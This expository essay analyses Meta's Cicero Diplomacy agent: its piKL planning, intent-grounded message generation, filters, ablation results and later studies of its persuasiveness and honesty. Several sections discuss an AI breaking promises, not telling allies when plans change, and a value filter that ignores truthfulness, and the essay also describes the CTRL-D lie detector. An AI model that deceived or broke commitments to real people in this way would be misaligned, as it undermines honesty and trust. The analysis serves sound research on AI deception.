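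The two numbers differ because they have different uses. A forecast of a person should include that person's habits and mistakes to be accurate, but Cicero's own orders don't need to reproduce a typical player's mistakes. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* makes this argument for Diplodocus, which should come closer to a best response to human behaviour than to a copy of it. Yet Cicero's λ for its own orders is 30 times the value Diplodocus used on most turns. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a higher value because Cicero had made promises, and they wanted it to prefer orders that agreed with its messages when several actions had similar values.

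The example of Germany and England shows how much a promise counts. Suppose Cicero plays England and has told Germany that it will support the attack on Prussia, so the anchor policy now gives 0.8 to supporting and 0.2 to sailing into Berlin. The promise is worth 0.003 × log 4, about 0.004. If Cicero puts the probability of a German attack at p, taking Berlin is worth 0.06p − 0.02 more than keeping its word, before the anchor term is counted. Without the anchor term, Cicero would take Berlin whenever p is above 0.33. With it, p has to be above 0.40. The promise therefore changes Cicero's orders only when p is between 0.33 and 0.40, where Cicero keeps a promise it would otherwise break.

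The same calculation applies to Russia's false thanks. Suppose the anchor policy gives 85 per cent to Belgium and 5 per cent to Norway after the message. This gives Belgium an advantage of 0.0085, so Cicero still goes to Norway if Norway is better by more than that. A false claim of agreement can still change a close decision, as a real agreement can. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that planning eliminates the weakness.

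When every action has the same expected score, only the second term, which favors humanlike play, affects Cicero's choice. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official explained that when Cicero is certain to lose, it tries to play as a human would, which may mean retaliating against whoever attacked it. Cicero learned this behavior from human games and retaliates only when doing so doesn't lower its expected score.

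### Promises and lies

Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to predict other players' moves with piKL, without ever estimating whether a message is a lie. In piKL, a promise affects the prediction through the anchor policy, and the promiser's interests affect it through expected scores.

In the earlier example, Cicero plays Germany and must decide whether to trust England. If Germany attacks, England scores 0.16 for supporting the attack and 0.20 for taking Berlin. If the anchor policy gives support a probability of 0.6 before England writes anything, piKL's forecast of support, averaged over Cicero's six values of λ, is only 0.23. If England then promises support and the anchor probability rises to 0.8, the forecast rises to 0.35, still below the 0.5 at which Germany should attack. If supporting instead scored England 0.04 more than taking Berlin, the forecast after the same promise would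 be 0.94.

A promise from England, for example, affects Cicero's prediction of England's moves, but how much depends on whether England would gain by breaking it. Bakhtin and colleagues note that planning filters out poor actions that a message might suggest, such as those that rest on a promise "too good to be true". Because the anchor policy learned from games in which people lied, a promise should raise the probability of the promised move only roughly in line with how often people kept such promises.

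This method fails in predictable ways. If a loyal ally and a schemer would both gain from an attack, Cicero doubts their promises equally unless something in their messages or recent orders distinguishes them. It also believes a false promise if breaking it seems to gain the liar little. A person might notice that England's answers have become shorter and less specific. The anchor policy could have learned to use such cues from its training games, but nobody has shown that it did.

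The designers' main illustration is a game in which Cicero is France and is locked in a fight with England that neither side benefits from. Cicero has just proposed that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues then compare three possible replies:

| England's reply | Cicero's forecast or assessment | Cicero's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | 85 per cent that England withdraws to the North Sea | Withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast |
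| Refuses, because it expects to be stabbed | About 90 per cent that England attacks | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps the armies on the coast |
| Agrees to leave the Channel if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Giving up Kiel and Holland would leave France too vulnerable | Withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are |

Only England's reply differs between the three cases, so the forecast is responding to what England wrote. The third reply shows the role of expected scores. It is as friendly as the first, and a program that imitated people's responses to friendly messages might have moved both armies. Cicero can refuse without judging whether England is sincere, because it would lose too much if England were lying. It still makes the less risky concession. The designers chose this one position because it shows the method working, so it doesn't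 show how often the forecasts are right.

### Values learned without conversation

All these calculations need a value function. The records of human games provide only about 100,000 final results, which are a very noisy guide to what a mid-game position was worth. Self-play can supply as many games as needed, and Cicero's designers kept it close to human play with a fixed anchor policy, as they had for Diplodocus. They also had to account for the dialogue between players.

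Having seven copies of Cicero write to one another in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Bakhtin and colleagues realized this was unnecessary because the orders in human games already reflect what players have agreed. If French armies attack Munich with German support far more often than chance would produce, the players must have been coordinating. A model that predicts all seven countries' orders together can learn this pattern without reading any messages.

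They therefore trained a joint anchor policy on human games, with only the board and recent orders as input. It assigns a probability to a whole combination of orders, a = (a₁, …, a₇). Their version of piKL for self-play, CoShar (for "correlated and shared") piKL, changes the joint policy as follows:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ)

The sum runs over the seven players, and Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from its own part of the combination. The method differs from ordinary piKL in its joint anchor policy, τ(a). In the example of Munich and the Ruhr, France and Germany would choose the same province half the time under separate anchor policies, but 90% of the time under the joint anchor. The exponential term then adjusts the probability of each combination according to what each player gains from it. If the players' orders in human games were independent, the two methods would be identical.

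Cicero could not compute this formula in full, because seven players with 35 actions each have more than 10¹⁰ combinations of actions. The designers instead used an approximation that takes only one small step per turn. It samples combinations from the current policy to estimate each player's expected scores, samples actions for each player separately, and then reweights them with the joint anchor, much as Cicero does when it merges its forecasts. Training moves the policy towards the result and the value function towards the scores expected under that result. With λ set at 0.03 and the anchor fixed throughout, self-play stayed close to human play while the policy improved.

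Bakhtin and colleagues compared a value function trained in this way, for coordinated play, with the kind used for Diplodocus, which treats players' choices as independent. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent with the new value function scored 55 per cent and one with the older kind scored 47. Among search agents that acted independently, the older kind did better, with 26 per cent against 22. The new value function is preferable because only the setting with coordinated orders resembles a game with messages.

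The different parts of Cicero's forecasts therefore have different origins:

| Part | Where it came from | Does it see messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy used in games | Imitation of human games and their messages | Yes |
| Joint anchor policy used in self-play | Imitation of human orders | No |
| Fast policy and value function | Self-play, held close to the joint anchor | No |
| The piKL calculations, the weights and the choice of orders | The designers | Only through the anchor policy |

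Cicero learned to connect what people write with what they then do only by imitating human players. Self-play never rewarded it for detecting a lie or penalised it for believing one. Through self-play, it learned how much positions are worth and which orders tend to go together among players who can make private agreements. If Cicero correctly discounts a false promise, it does so using an estimate of how people respond to such messages, learned from human records, and an estimate of what the liar stood to gain, learned from self-play.

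### What the planner leaves out

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about conversation only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

Messages can change Cicero's forecast of what players will do this turn, but the value function that assesses the outcome takes only the board and recent orders as input. Suppose Cicero breaks a promise to Germany in the spring. By autumn, Germany's angry messages are part of the conversation, and Cicero may forecast hostile orders from Germany. But when Cicero was considering the betrayal in the spring, it could not account for those messages or the anger behind them. It could account only for what usually happens after such an attack, as far as the board and orders reveal it. Cicero likewise cannot calculate that a sacrifice for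 Germany now would earn its trust for the next three years.

Meta AI went further in its announcement, claiming that Cicero can deduce that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and work out a strategy to win that player's favour. The planner described in the paper has no step that could do this. Cicero did write messages about long-term alliances, as the people in its training data had, and its value function may favour positions in which a neighbour would make a useful ally, but neither amounts to a plan for gaining someone's trust.

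A later experiment by other researchers is consistent with this limit. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, in which the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation began. When a person suggested a move that was not already in the recipient's plan, other people adopted it 21.1 per cent of the time and Cicero adopted it 8.6 per cent of the time. A planner that follows a suggestion only if it scores well this turn should be hard to persuade. However, the researchers identified suggestions with an automatic parser that made mistakes, and some of the gap may reflect bad advice from people, since Cicero won 20 of the games.

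The players in these games knew that a program was taking part. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5 per cent) as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues link the difference to a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. That belief would be roughly right, because Cicero can respond to a lie on later turns only to the extent that the anchor policy has learned to do so from people's reactions to being lied to.

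## How Cicero turns plans into messages

The language model that writes Cicero's messages is separate from the planner. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a general model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained it to predict each message in the human games from what its writer could see. A model trained only this way writes what a person might have written in that position, so it could offer Germany support in Prussia while the planner was sending the same fleet to Berlin. The designers therefore also gave the model the orders that the message should fit, which they call the message's intent.

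### Orders for two players

A message's intent is the set of actions its sender and recipient are most likely to take, on the current turn and the next few, if neither writes anything more. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives a made-up example from autumn 1902, in which Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea because it "can't have italy in the AEG" (the Aegean). The intent lists four Turkish orders, including the fleet's move to the Ionian, and five Austrian ones, including the support for that move, along with both players' orders for the following spring. The message refers to only two of the nine autumn orders, and it includes a reason for the request, which the intent does not.

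The designers represented intent as orders because the planner already works with orders and can pick good ones, so the language model has little need to learn which moves are legal or sensible. The designers also considered richer kinds of intent, such as the orders of third parties or a particular tone, but these would have been harder to extract from human messages and harder for the planner to choose. Cicero therefore cannot plan to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a piece of information at a useful moment, though its messages often do these things, only because the language model imitates people who did.

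Bakhtin and colleagues tried three intents in one opening position, with Cicero playing England. When the intent was a convoy to Belgium, the model asked France and Germany for support. When it was a convoy to Norway and a move to the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia, the model told Germany about both moves. When it was a convoy to Norway and support for France in Belgium, the model offered France that support. The messages are consistent with the planned orders but can leave some out. Under both the second and third intents, Russia got the same polite question about Norway, with no mention of the Barents Sea.

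### Labelling 12.9 million messages

To learn how to express intents, the language model needs examples of messages paired with the intents behind them. The human games include the messages but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. The orders that the two players later wrote are an unreliable substitute, because players sometimes change their plans after a message and sometimes lie. Suppose England promises Germany support in Prussia and then takes Berlin. If the training example pairs the promise with the move to Berlin, the model learns to promise support when it plans to take Berlin.

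The designers instead trained another network, the intent model, to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. They first removed the turns on which somebody had probably lied from its training data. To find them, they wrote a set of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn" and took a dialogue model that had no intents. They used it to calculate how likely one player would be to send another such an accusation at the start of the next turn:

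lie score = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j | D, s′)

The sum runs over the accusations m. D is the turn's conversation, s′ is the position after everyone has moved, and the maximum picks out the pair of players with the highest total. The score is high when the words and the orders fit so badly that a complaint would be natural, even if nobody complained in the actual game. The designers dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores. This method probably misses lies that the next position does not expose, such as a false report of what a third player said.

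The intent model labels each message using only the conversation up to that point, so later changes of plan cannot affect the label. When it predicts the recipient's orders, it uses only the messages between the sender and recipient, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else. The designers also added a message from each player to the other after the real one, saying, "I've entered those orders."

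These false confirmations rely on the same tendency that let Russia's false thanks mislead Cicero's imitation model. They make the intent model predict what the two players would do if they had agreed to whatever the message proposes. If England asks Germany to leave Berlin empty, the label will probably show Germany leaving it empty, even if the real Germany was unlikely to do so. The label for a request therefore describes what the sender is asking for, which differs slightly from the paper's definition of an intent.

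The designers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand with the orders each one expressed. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" expresses an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A label counted as correct if it contained the marked orders.

| Version of the intent model | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77 |
| Started from a network already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87 |
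| Also given the two added confirmations | 93 |
| Also trained without the likely lies | 97 |

Removing the likely lies corrected about eight of the 194 labels. The test is small and covers only messages that express particular orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark the moves mentioned in 8,878 utterances from human games, and 4,412 mentioned none. When a message mentions no moves, its label can only be a forecast of what the two players will probably do.

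### Why this does not teach honesty

The lie score affected only the training of the intent model. The language model that writes Cicero's messages also trained on the lies, each labelled as far as possible with the orders the message claimed. It therefore learned from England's false promise, just as it would from a sincere one, that a promise of support goes with a plan to give support. The example did not show whether England kept its promise.

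The labels thus link a message to the plan it expresses. If the language model were given a plan that Cicero did not intend to carry out, it would presumably write an equally convincing promise. A message about Cicero's own orders is truthful when the intent contains Cicero's real plan, which the designers ensured for the current turn. The intent covers only two players' orders, so it does not determine whether Cicero is telling the truth when it writes that France has been complaining about Germany.

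### Choosing an intent during play

During a game, Cicero plans before it writes. Its planner considers one list of candidate actions for Cicero and another for the recipient. A separate network, the imitation intent model, adds one action to each list, based on its prediction of what a person would be likely to discuss next in that conversation. The planner then chooses a single action for Cicero, which becomes Cicero's half of the intent. The designers allowed only one so that Cicero's messages would match its orders.

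Basing messages on its real plan makes Cicero more honest and easier to cooperate with, but it can also reveal an attack to the victim. People seldom warn the player they are about to attack, so the language model has few examples of messages that go with a hostile plan. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the more truthful Cicero became, the more likely it was to give away its tactics, but that it performed better even when it announced its attacks. He gave no figures, and the designers still thought such leaks serious enough to build a filter against them.

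The other half of the intent is an action for the recipient. Cicero considers only plausible actions, meaning those at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action under both the planner's forecast of the recipient and the imitation intent model. From these, it picks the one with the highest expected score for itself, given its own planned action.

Suppose Cicero plays Germany and plans to attack Prussia. The invented figures below cover four actions by England, and other actions share the remaining probability:

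| England's action | Planner's forecast | Imitation intent model | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the attack | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Keeps the fleet in the Baltic without helping | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Moves on Berlin | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Supports the attack and gives up Denmark | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cicero would benefit most if England gave up Denmark, and people ask for such things. But England would lose too much, so the planner gives that action less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. The move on Berlin fails the other test because people rarely discuss it. Of the two remaining actions, Cicero prefers the support, so it asks England for it. If no action passes both tests, Cicero uses the one with the highest probability under the imitation intent model.

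Cicero decides what to persuade someone to do through this choice alone. The planner's forecast accounts for self-interest as well as habit, so the plausible actions include some that would benefit the recipient but that a typical person might overlook. Cicero can suggest one of these actions, but the planner doesn't choose arguments for it. Any reasons in the message come from the language model's imitation of people.

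In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people adopted 10.9 per cent of Cicero's suggestions for moves they had not already planned, about half the rate for suggestions from other people. The gap may not be entirely due to the messages, because the players became fairly good at telling which player was Cicero.

#### Later turns and changed plans

The planner supplies intents only for the current turn. For later turns, up to the next round of movement, the imitation intent model fills in the most likely orders that fit the current plan. The designers decided that planning these orders carefully was not worth the time because the future position was so uncertain. If Cicero tells Germany in the spring that it will help in Munich in the autumn, the offer reflects what people tend to plan in such conversations. The planner starts again in the autumn and is not bound by the offer.

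Even a message about the current turn can become false before the deadline, because later messages may change Cicero's plan. A separate model decides whether Cicero should write to a player, based on the conversation and the board but not Cicero's intent. The designers added rules to make Cicero talk more, since the highest-rated 5 per cent of human players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. One rule makes Cicero try to write to a player if its first plan for the turn has either of them supporting or convoying the other, or has both attacking the same opponent. No rule makes Cicero write because its plan has changed, so if it promises Germany support and then decides against it, it may not tell Germany.

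For speed, Cicero ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine. A message from France did not interrupt Cicero while it was writing to Germany, so it could send Germany an offer based on a plan that France's message had already made out of date.

In the Reddit session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". The design supports this claim for what Cicero says about its own orders for the current turn, when it writes the message, but not for what it says about later turns or other players.

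### Filtering the messages

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally or make another player suspect it was a program. The language model often contradicted earlier conversations or referred to moves that had never happened. Cicero therefore generates candidate messages and runs them through several filters before sending one.

#### Nonsense

Sixteen classifiers check for messages that make no sense. The designers trained them to distinguish real human messages from corrupted ones, and made each kind of corruption resemble a mistake the language model makes. They swapped place names, for example changing "Move to Paris this turn" to "Move to Picardy this turn". They deleted earlier messages so that a real reply no longer followed from the conversation. They also blanked out half the words in a message and had a weaker model, without access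 to the board, fill the gaps with plausible but often wrong text. Some classifiers specialise in numbers, negations or bad explanations, such as a false reason after "because".

Cicero rejects a message if any of its sixteen classifiers gives it a probability of being nonsense above that classifier's threshold. The designers tuned the thresholds on 1,448 messages, of which experts labelled 348 as nonsense. The classifiers caught 90 per cent of the nonsense but flagged 63 per cent of all the messages, so they must also have rejected about 55 per cent of the sensible ones. On a separate set of 362 messages, they caught 83 per cent of the nonsense. Cicero can reject so many sensible messages because it can always generate another.

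In games against people, Cicero's classifiers rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked. Filtering this strictly risks letting through only bland messages, because a reply like "ok" is rarely wrong. The filters reduced the median message length by 7.3 per cent, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters.

#### Messages that contradict the plan

The language model sometimes writes a message that conflicts with its intent. To detect this, Cicero uses a network that predicts orders from conversations. It calculates the probability of its own planned action with and without the candidate message, and drops the message if adding it lowers the probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero is playing England and plans to support Germany in Prussia, it rejects the message "I may need the fleet at home" if that message lowers the probability of the plan from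 0.60 to 0.45. A message about the weather barely changes the probability, so it passes this check.

The designers calibrated this check on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero. Experts found that 20 of them contradicted the intent, and the check caught 13 of these, or 65 per cent. That percentage is rough because it is based on only 20 contradictions. The check also rejected 24 per cent of the other messages, roughly 240. An expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero agreed that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but thought that many were poor or "generic waffle" and that rejecting them improved the conversations.

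The check compares the message only with Cicero's planned action for the current turn. It can therefore miss a false statement about Cicero's later plans or about another player if the statement doesn't make the planned action seem less likely.

#### Messages that would hurt Cicero's position

The value filter compares the likely effects of different messages on the recipient. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero adds the message to the conversation, computes a new anchor policy and runs piKL again to forecast the recipient's orders. The message's value is the expected score of Cicero's planned action against that forecast.

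Suppose Cicero is England and plans to support Germany. By the scores in the earlier example, England gets 0.16 if Germany attacks and 0.14 if it guards Berlin. If a clear promise makes a German attack 80 per cent likely, the plan's expected value is 0.156. If a vague reply makes an attack only 40 per cent likely, the expected value is 0.148. Suppose instead that Cicero plans to take Berlin, which is worth 0.20 if Germany attacks and 0.12 if it stays on guard. A message that hints at this plan and cuts the chance of an attack from 60 to 20 per cent lowers the expected value from 0.168 to 0.136. The filter is meant to catch such leaks. The calculation ignores whether a message is true, which is relevant to reports that Cicero deceived other players.

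Cicero uses the filter only when the highest and lowest of the eight values differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. The designers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15 per cent of the time. When it does, Cicero drops the three lowest-valued messages and picks at random among the rest. The designers preferred this to always sending the highest-valued message because they wanted to remove the worst mistakes without restricting the conversation too much.

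Besides predicting orders from past conversation, Cicero forecasts how its own messages will change what the recipient does. The forecast assumes that the recipient does not know which action Cicero has chosen. Like the rest of Cicero's planning, it ignores how a message affects later relationships.

In 127 situations, expert players compared a message that Cicero's filter had accepted with one it had rejected. When they had a preference, they favoured the accepted message 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The filter therefore seems to help, although the experts preferred the rejected message in the other 38 per cent of these cases.

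#### Simpler checks

Cicero's other filters use lists and rules to reject exact repetitions, insults and strings of very short messages. They also reject messages containing any of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", because people on the website often chat about their lives and the language model would otherwise invent personal details. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, these rules removed about 15 per cent, mostly for being too short.

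Some mistakes still got past Cicero's filters. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. When Italy agreed, Cicero replied that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy pointed out that the idea had been Cicero's. Cicero may have changed its plan between the two messages. The intent does not include earlier proposals, so only the text of the conversation could have prevented the contradiction. Meta AI published the exchange in its announcement and acknowledged that the filters are not perfect.

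### Message quality with and without intents

To find out how much intents improve the messages, the designers compared Cicero's language model with two simpler versions. One saw only the conversation, and the other also saw the board and other information about the game. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from all three models in 126 situations from human games. They judged whether each message was consistent with the position and with the plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average person would write.

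| Model sees | Consistent with the position (%) | Consistent with the plan (%) | High quality (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9 | 76.2 | 20.6 | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game | 84.1 | 83.3 | 29.4 | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game and intent | 87.3 | 92.9 | 37.3 | 7.70 |

Giving the model the game state accounts for most of the improvement in consistency with the position. Adding intents raised the number of messages consistent with the position by only four, which could easily be chance. It helped most with consistency with the plan, which rose from 105 to 117 of 126 messages. The number of high-quality messages rose from 37 to 47, so most of the full model's messages still fell short of that standard.

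Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or part of a word in real human messages. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options. The drop from 7.94 to 7.70 shows that the language model uses the intents. It is weaker evidence that the model writes better messages, because the intent model read each message before labelling it, so the label reveals part of the message's content.

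The raters had co-written the Cicero paper and had chosen the situations because they found them interesting. They knew that programs had written all the messages, but not which program had written each one. Their ratings are the only evidence from human judges of what intents add, because the team never tested a version without intents in games with people. MetaAI_Official called control by intents "critical" to the research and said that a program without it would probably have frustrated the other players and revealed that it was a program.

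## What each part of Cicero contributed, and how well it read people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a league on webdiplomacy.net. The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told these players during a game that one of them was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' 12.4. Cicero's high score lowers its opponents' average, because the other six players share whatever it leaves. A fairer comparison is with an average player's 14.3 per cent, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Diplodocus's scores over 50 games against people had a standard error of about 4 points, so Cicero's score over 40 games is probably no more precise.

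Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. By average score it came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 players with more than one game it came fourth, which is the "top 10%" in the paper's summary. Among the 19 with at least five games it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1 per cent over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league that had 21 participants. Only each participant's best three games counted, which helps those who play often, and only six of the 21 played five or more.

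The short turns probably helped too, since Cicero could hold its six conversations at once while a person had to fit them all into five minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also hid its mistakes, and they expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder. One player said in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but no message during the games showed that anyone suspected it.

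### Where the parts came from

The league tested only the complete program. To find out what produced the score, it helps to sort Cicero's parts by origin:

| Origin | Parts that predict and plan | Parts that write messages |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | The piKL calculations, the separate forecast for each rival, the method of combining them, the rule for choosing orders | The use of planned orders as intents, the rules for choosing them, the checks on a message's consistency and value |
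| Human games | The anchor policy that reads messages, the joint anchor policy that kept self-play close to human play | The language model, the models that label and propose intents, the nonsense classifiers, the model that decides when to write |
| Self-play | The value function, the fast policy | None |

Even the two self-play networks started from networks trained on human games. The designers also supplied some text. The language model's opening messages were uneven in quality because it had no conversation to continue, so Cicero first showed it two messages by Diplomacy experts. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, the judges preferred the ones written with this help 73 per cent of the time.

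### Taking parts away

Bakhtin and colleagues removed parts of Cicero and played one copy of each altered version against six copies of another program, for 280 games per pairing. In some pairings the six opponents were imitation agents, which choose their orders and intents by predicting what a highly rated person would do and have no planner. In others they were copies of Cicero. The scores are percentages, with standard errors of 1.9 points or less:

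| One copy of | vs six imitation agents | vs six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8 | 8.2 |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Cicero that sends no messages | 13.7 | – |
| Cicero that neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Cicero that sends about four times as many messages | 50.4 | 15.7 |
| Imitation agent | 14.3 | 4.5 |
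| Imitation agent that sends no messages | 1.1 | – |
| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6 | 4.8 |

Self-play raised Cicero's score by about six percentage points against either set of opponents. Without it, Cicero still scored 25.8 per cent against imitation agents (coincidentally the same as its league score), so about two thirds of its lead over an average player came from human data and the designers' planning method.

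The planner helped whether the program was silent or talkative. In games against imitation agents, a silent Cicero scored 12.6 points more than a silent imitation agent, and a talkative Cicero scored 26.8 points more than a talkative one. An imitation agent playing against six Ciceros did very badly. It could read and write messages but could not check whether an order was good for it.

The results for messages are much harder to interpret. Against imitation agents, a program's score rose almost in step with the number of messages it sent, whatever they contained. Cicero scored slightly higher without intents and filters, probably because it sent more messages when there were no filters to reject them. Expert raters, however, had found its messages worse without intents. Diplodocus-High, a very strong player that sends no messages, scored only 11.3 per cent.

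Bakhtin and colleagues explain that players who exchange many friendly messages in human games are usually cooperating, so an agent trained to imitate human players acts like an ally when it receives many such messages, even insincere ones. Russia's false thanks misled Cicero's imitation model in this way.

In human games, negotiation is correlated with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiating tactics in games from webdiplomacy.net, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Players who used a tactic often also tended to write more overall. These correlations don't show how much of the gain came from the writing,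 because a player who is doing well may have more to discuss. An agent trained to imitate human players learns the pattern whether or not the writing caused the gains.

A test against imitation agents therefore can't show whether a program's messages are good, and the team doubts that such tests can reliably measure this. Playing against six Ciceros removes the reward for sending more messages, but then the messages have little effect. Sending four times as many raised Cicero's score by only 1.4 points, about one standard error, and being unable to send or read any lowered it by nearly four points.

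Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that when copies of Cicero played one another, the content of their messages made little difference to the results. They ran 180 games with seven copies in each, only three of which could communicate. In a third of the games the three sent ordinary messages, in another third they sent only the parts about game actions, and in the rest they sent random messages from old human games. Messages about game actions did best, gaining 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

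### Coordinating with people

The support orders that players gave one another in the league games are better evidence about people. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the supports for moves, given to or received from another power, where the supported move took place. They did the same for the orders Cicero would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message, and for the orders Diplodocus-High would have chosen in the same positions.

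| Orders from | Coordinated supports per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 |
| Cicero before negotiating | 2.1 |
| Cicero after negotiating | 2.6 |
| The people in the same games | 3.5 |

Negotiation closed a little over a third of the gap between Cicero's first plan and the human figure. Some of that gain comes from how the comparison was made, because Cicero's partners wrote their orders after talking to the real Cicero, and orders that ignored those conversations were bound to fit less well. The comparison with people doesn't have this problem, since both sets of orders are the ones the players submitted. So Cicero did coordinate less than the human players, even though it scored well above average.

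### Games against people who knew

In each of Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games, two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, which filled the other seats. The people knew that programs were taking part. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games usually ended after fourteen movement turns. Copies of Cicero won 20 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. Cicero had a clear advantage overall, but its size varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with 7.9 centres on average and people with 1.0, while as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

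Each player also guessed which opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured these guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of programs that players found with the share of their accusations that were right. It rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. The rise is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because about two thirds of a person's opponents were copies of Cicero, and a player who called every opponent a program would score about 0.8.

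The researchers counted how often a suggestion changed the recipient's plan. They also counted broken commitments, meaning orders that a player promised and then did not give. People marked any message they received that they believed was a lie.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that persuaded (%) | Messages with a broken commitment (%) | Messages the recipient thought were lies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
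| Person to person | 21.1 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Cicero to person | 10.9 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0 | 0.6 | – |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more persuasive and more deceptive than Cicero. The evidence on deception is weaker. Experts who checked about 4,800 messages confirmed only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the automatic detector. The detector relies only on orders, so it misses false offers of alliance and counts an honest change of plan as deception.

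The rates are also per message, and Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per seat as a person did. The detector found 1.3 broken commitments per Cicero player and 1.4 per human player, so by this measure someone would meet about as many broken promises playing against Cicero as against a person.

Yet people suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another. These suspicions were mostly wrong. In a sample of messages, players had marked 289 as lies, and experts agreed on only 5. The 14.4 per cent therefore reflects people's distrust of Cicero more than how often it lied. Players may have distrusted it partly because some messages contradicted earlier ones and partly because they knew a program was in the game.

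None of these figures directly measures how well Cicero recognised lies. People lied to it deliberately and it still won most of the games, but it could have done so either by discounting false promises or by playing well enough to survive believing them. Telling which would require counting how often it acted on a lie.

### Using Cicero's values to detect lies

Cicero's value function can help identify deceptive offers, even though Cicero itself never judges whether a message is a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used it to build a detector called CTRL-D. A parser extracts the orders that a message proposes, and the value function estimates what each player would gain or lose by following or breaking the proposal.

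Take the earlier example, in which England offers to support a German attack on Prussia and Germany had planned to guard Berlin. The detector calculates three numbers:

- The *bait* is what Germany gains by accepting if England keeps its word. Germany's score rises from 0.14 to 0.20, so the bait is 0.06.
- The *switch* is what Germany loses if it accepts and England takes Berlin instead. Its score falls from 0.20 to 0.08, a loss of 0.12.
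- The *edge* is what a treacherous England gains because Germany accepted. Moving on Berlin is worth 0.20 to England if Germany attacks and 0.12 if Germany stays on guard, so the edge is 0.08.

All three numbers would be the same if England were sincere, because they measure only how much there is to gain from a lie. To estimate whether this particular offer is a lie, the detector combines them with a numerical representation of the message's wording in a small network trained on games whose players had marked their own lies.

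The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, a precision of 95 per cent. But it found only 24 per cent of the lies. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta, was also given the board and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender. It found 55 per cent of the lies but flagged almost half of all the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. On a larger set of games from Meta, reviewers compared the promises that CTRL-D flagged with the orders the senders later gave, and confirmed 73 per cent of the flags.

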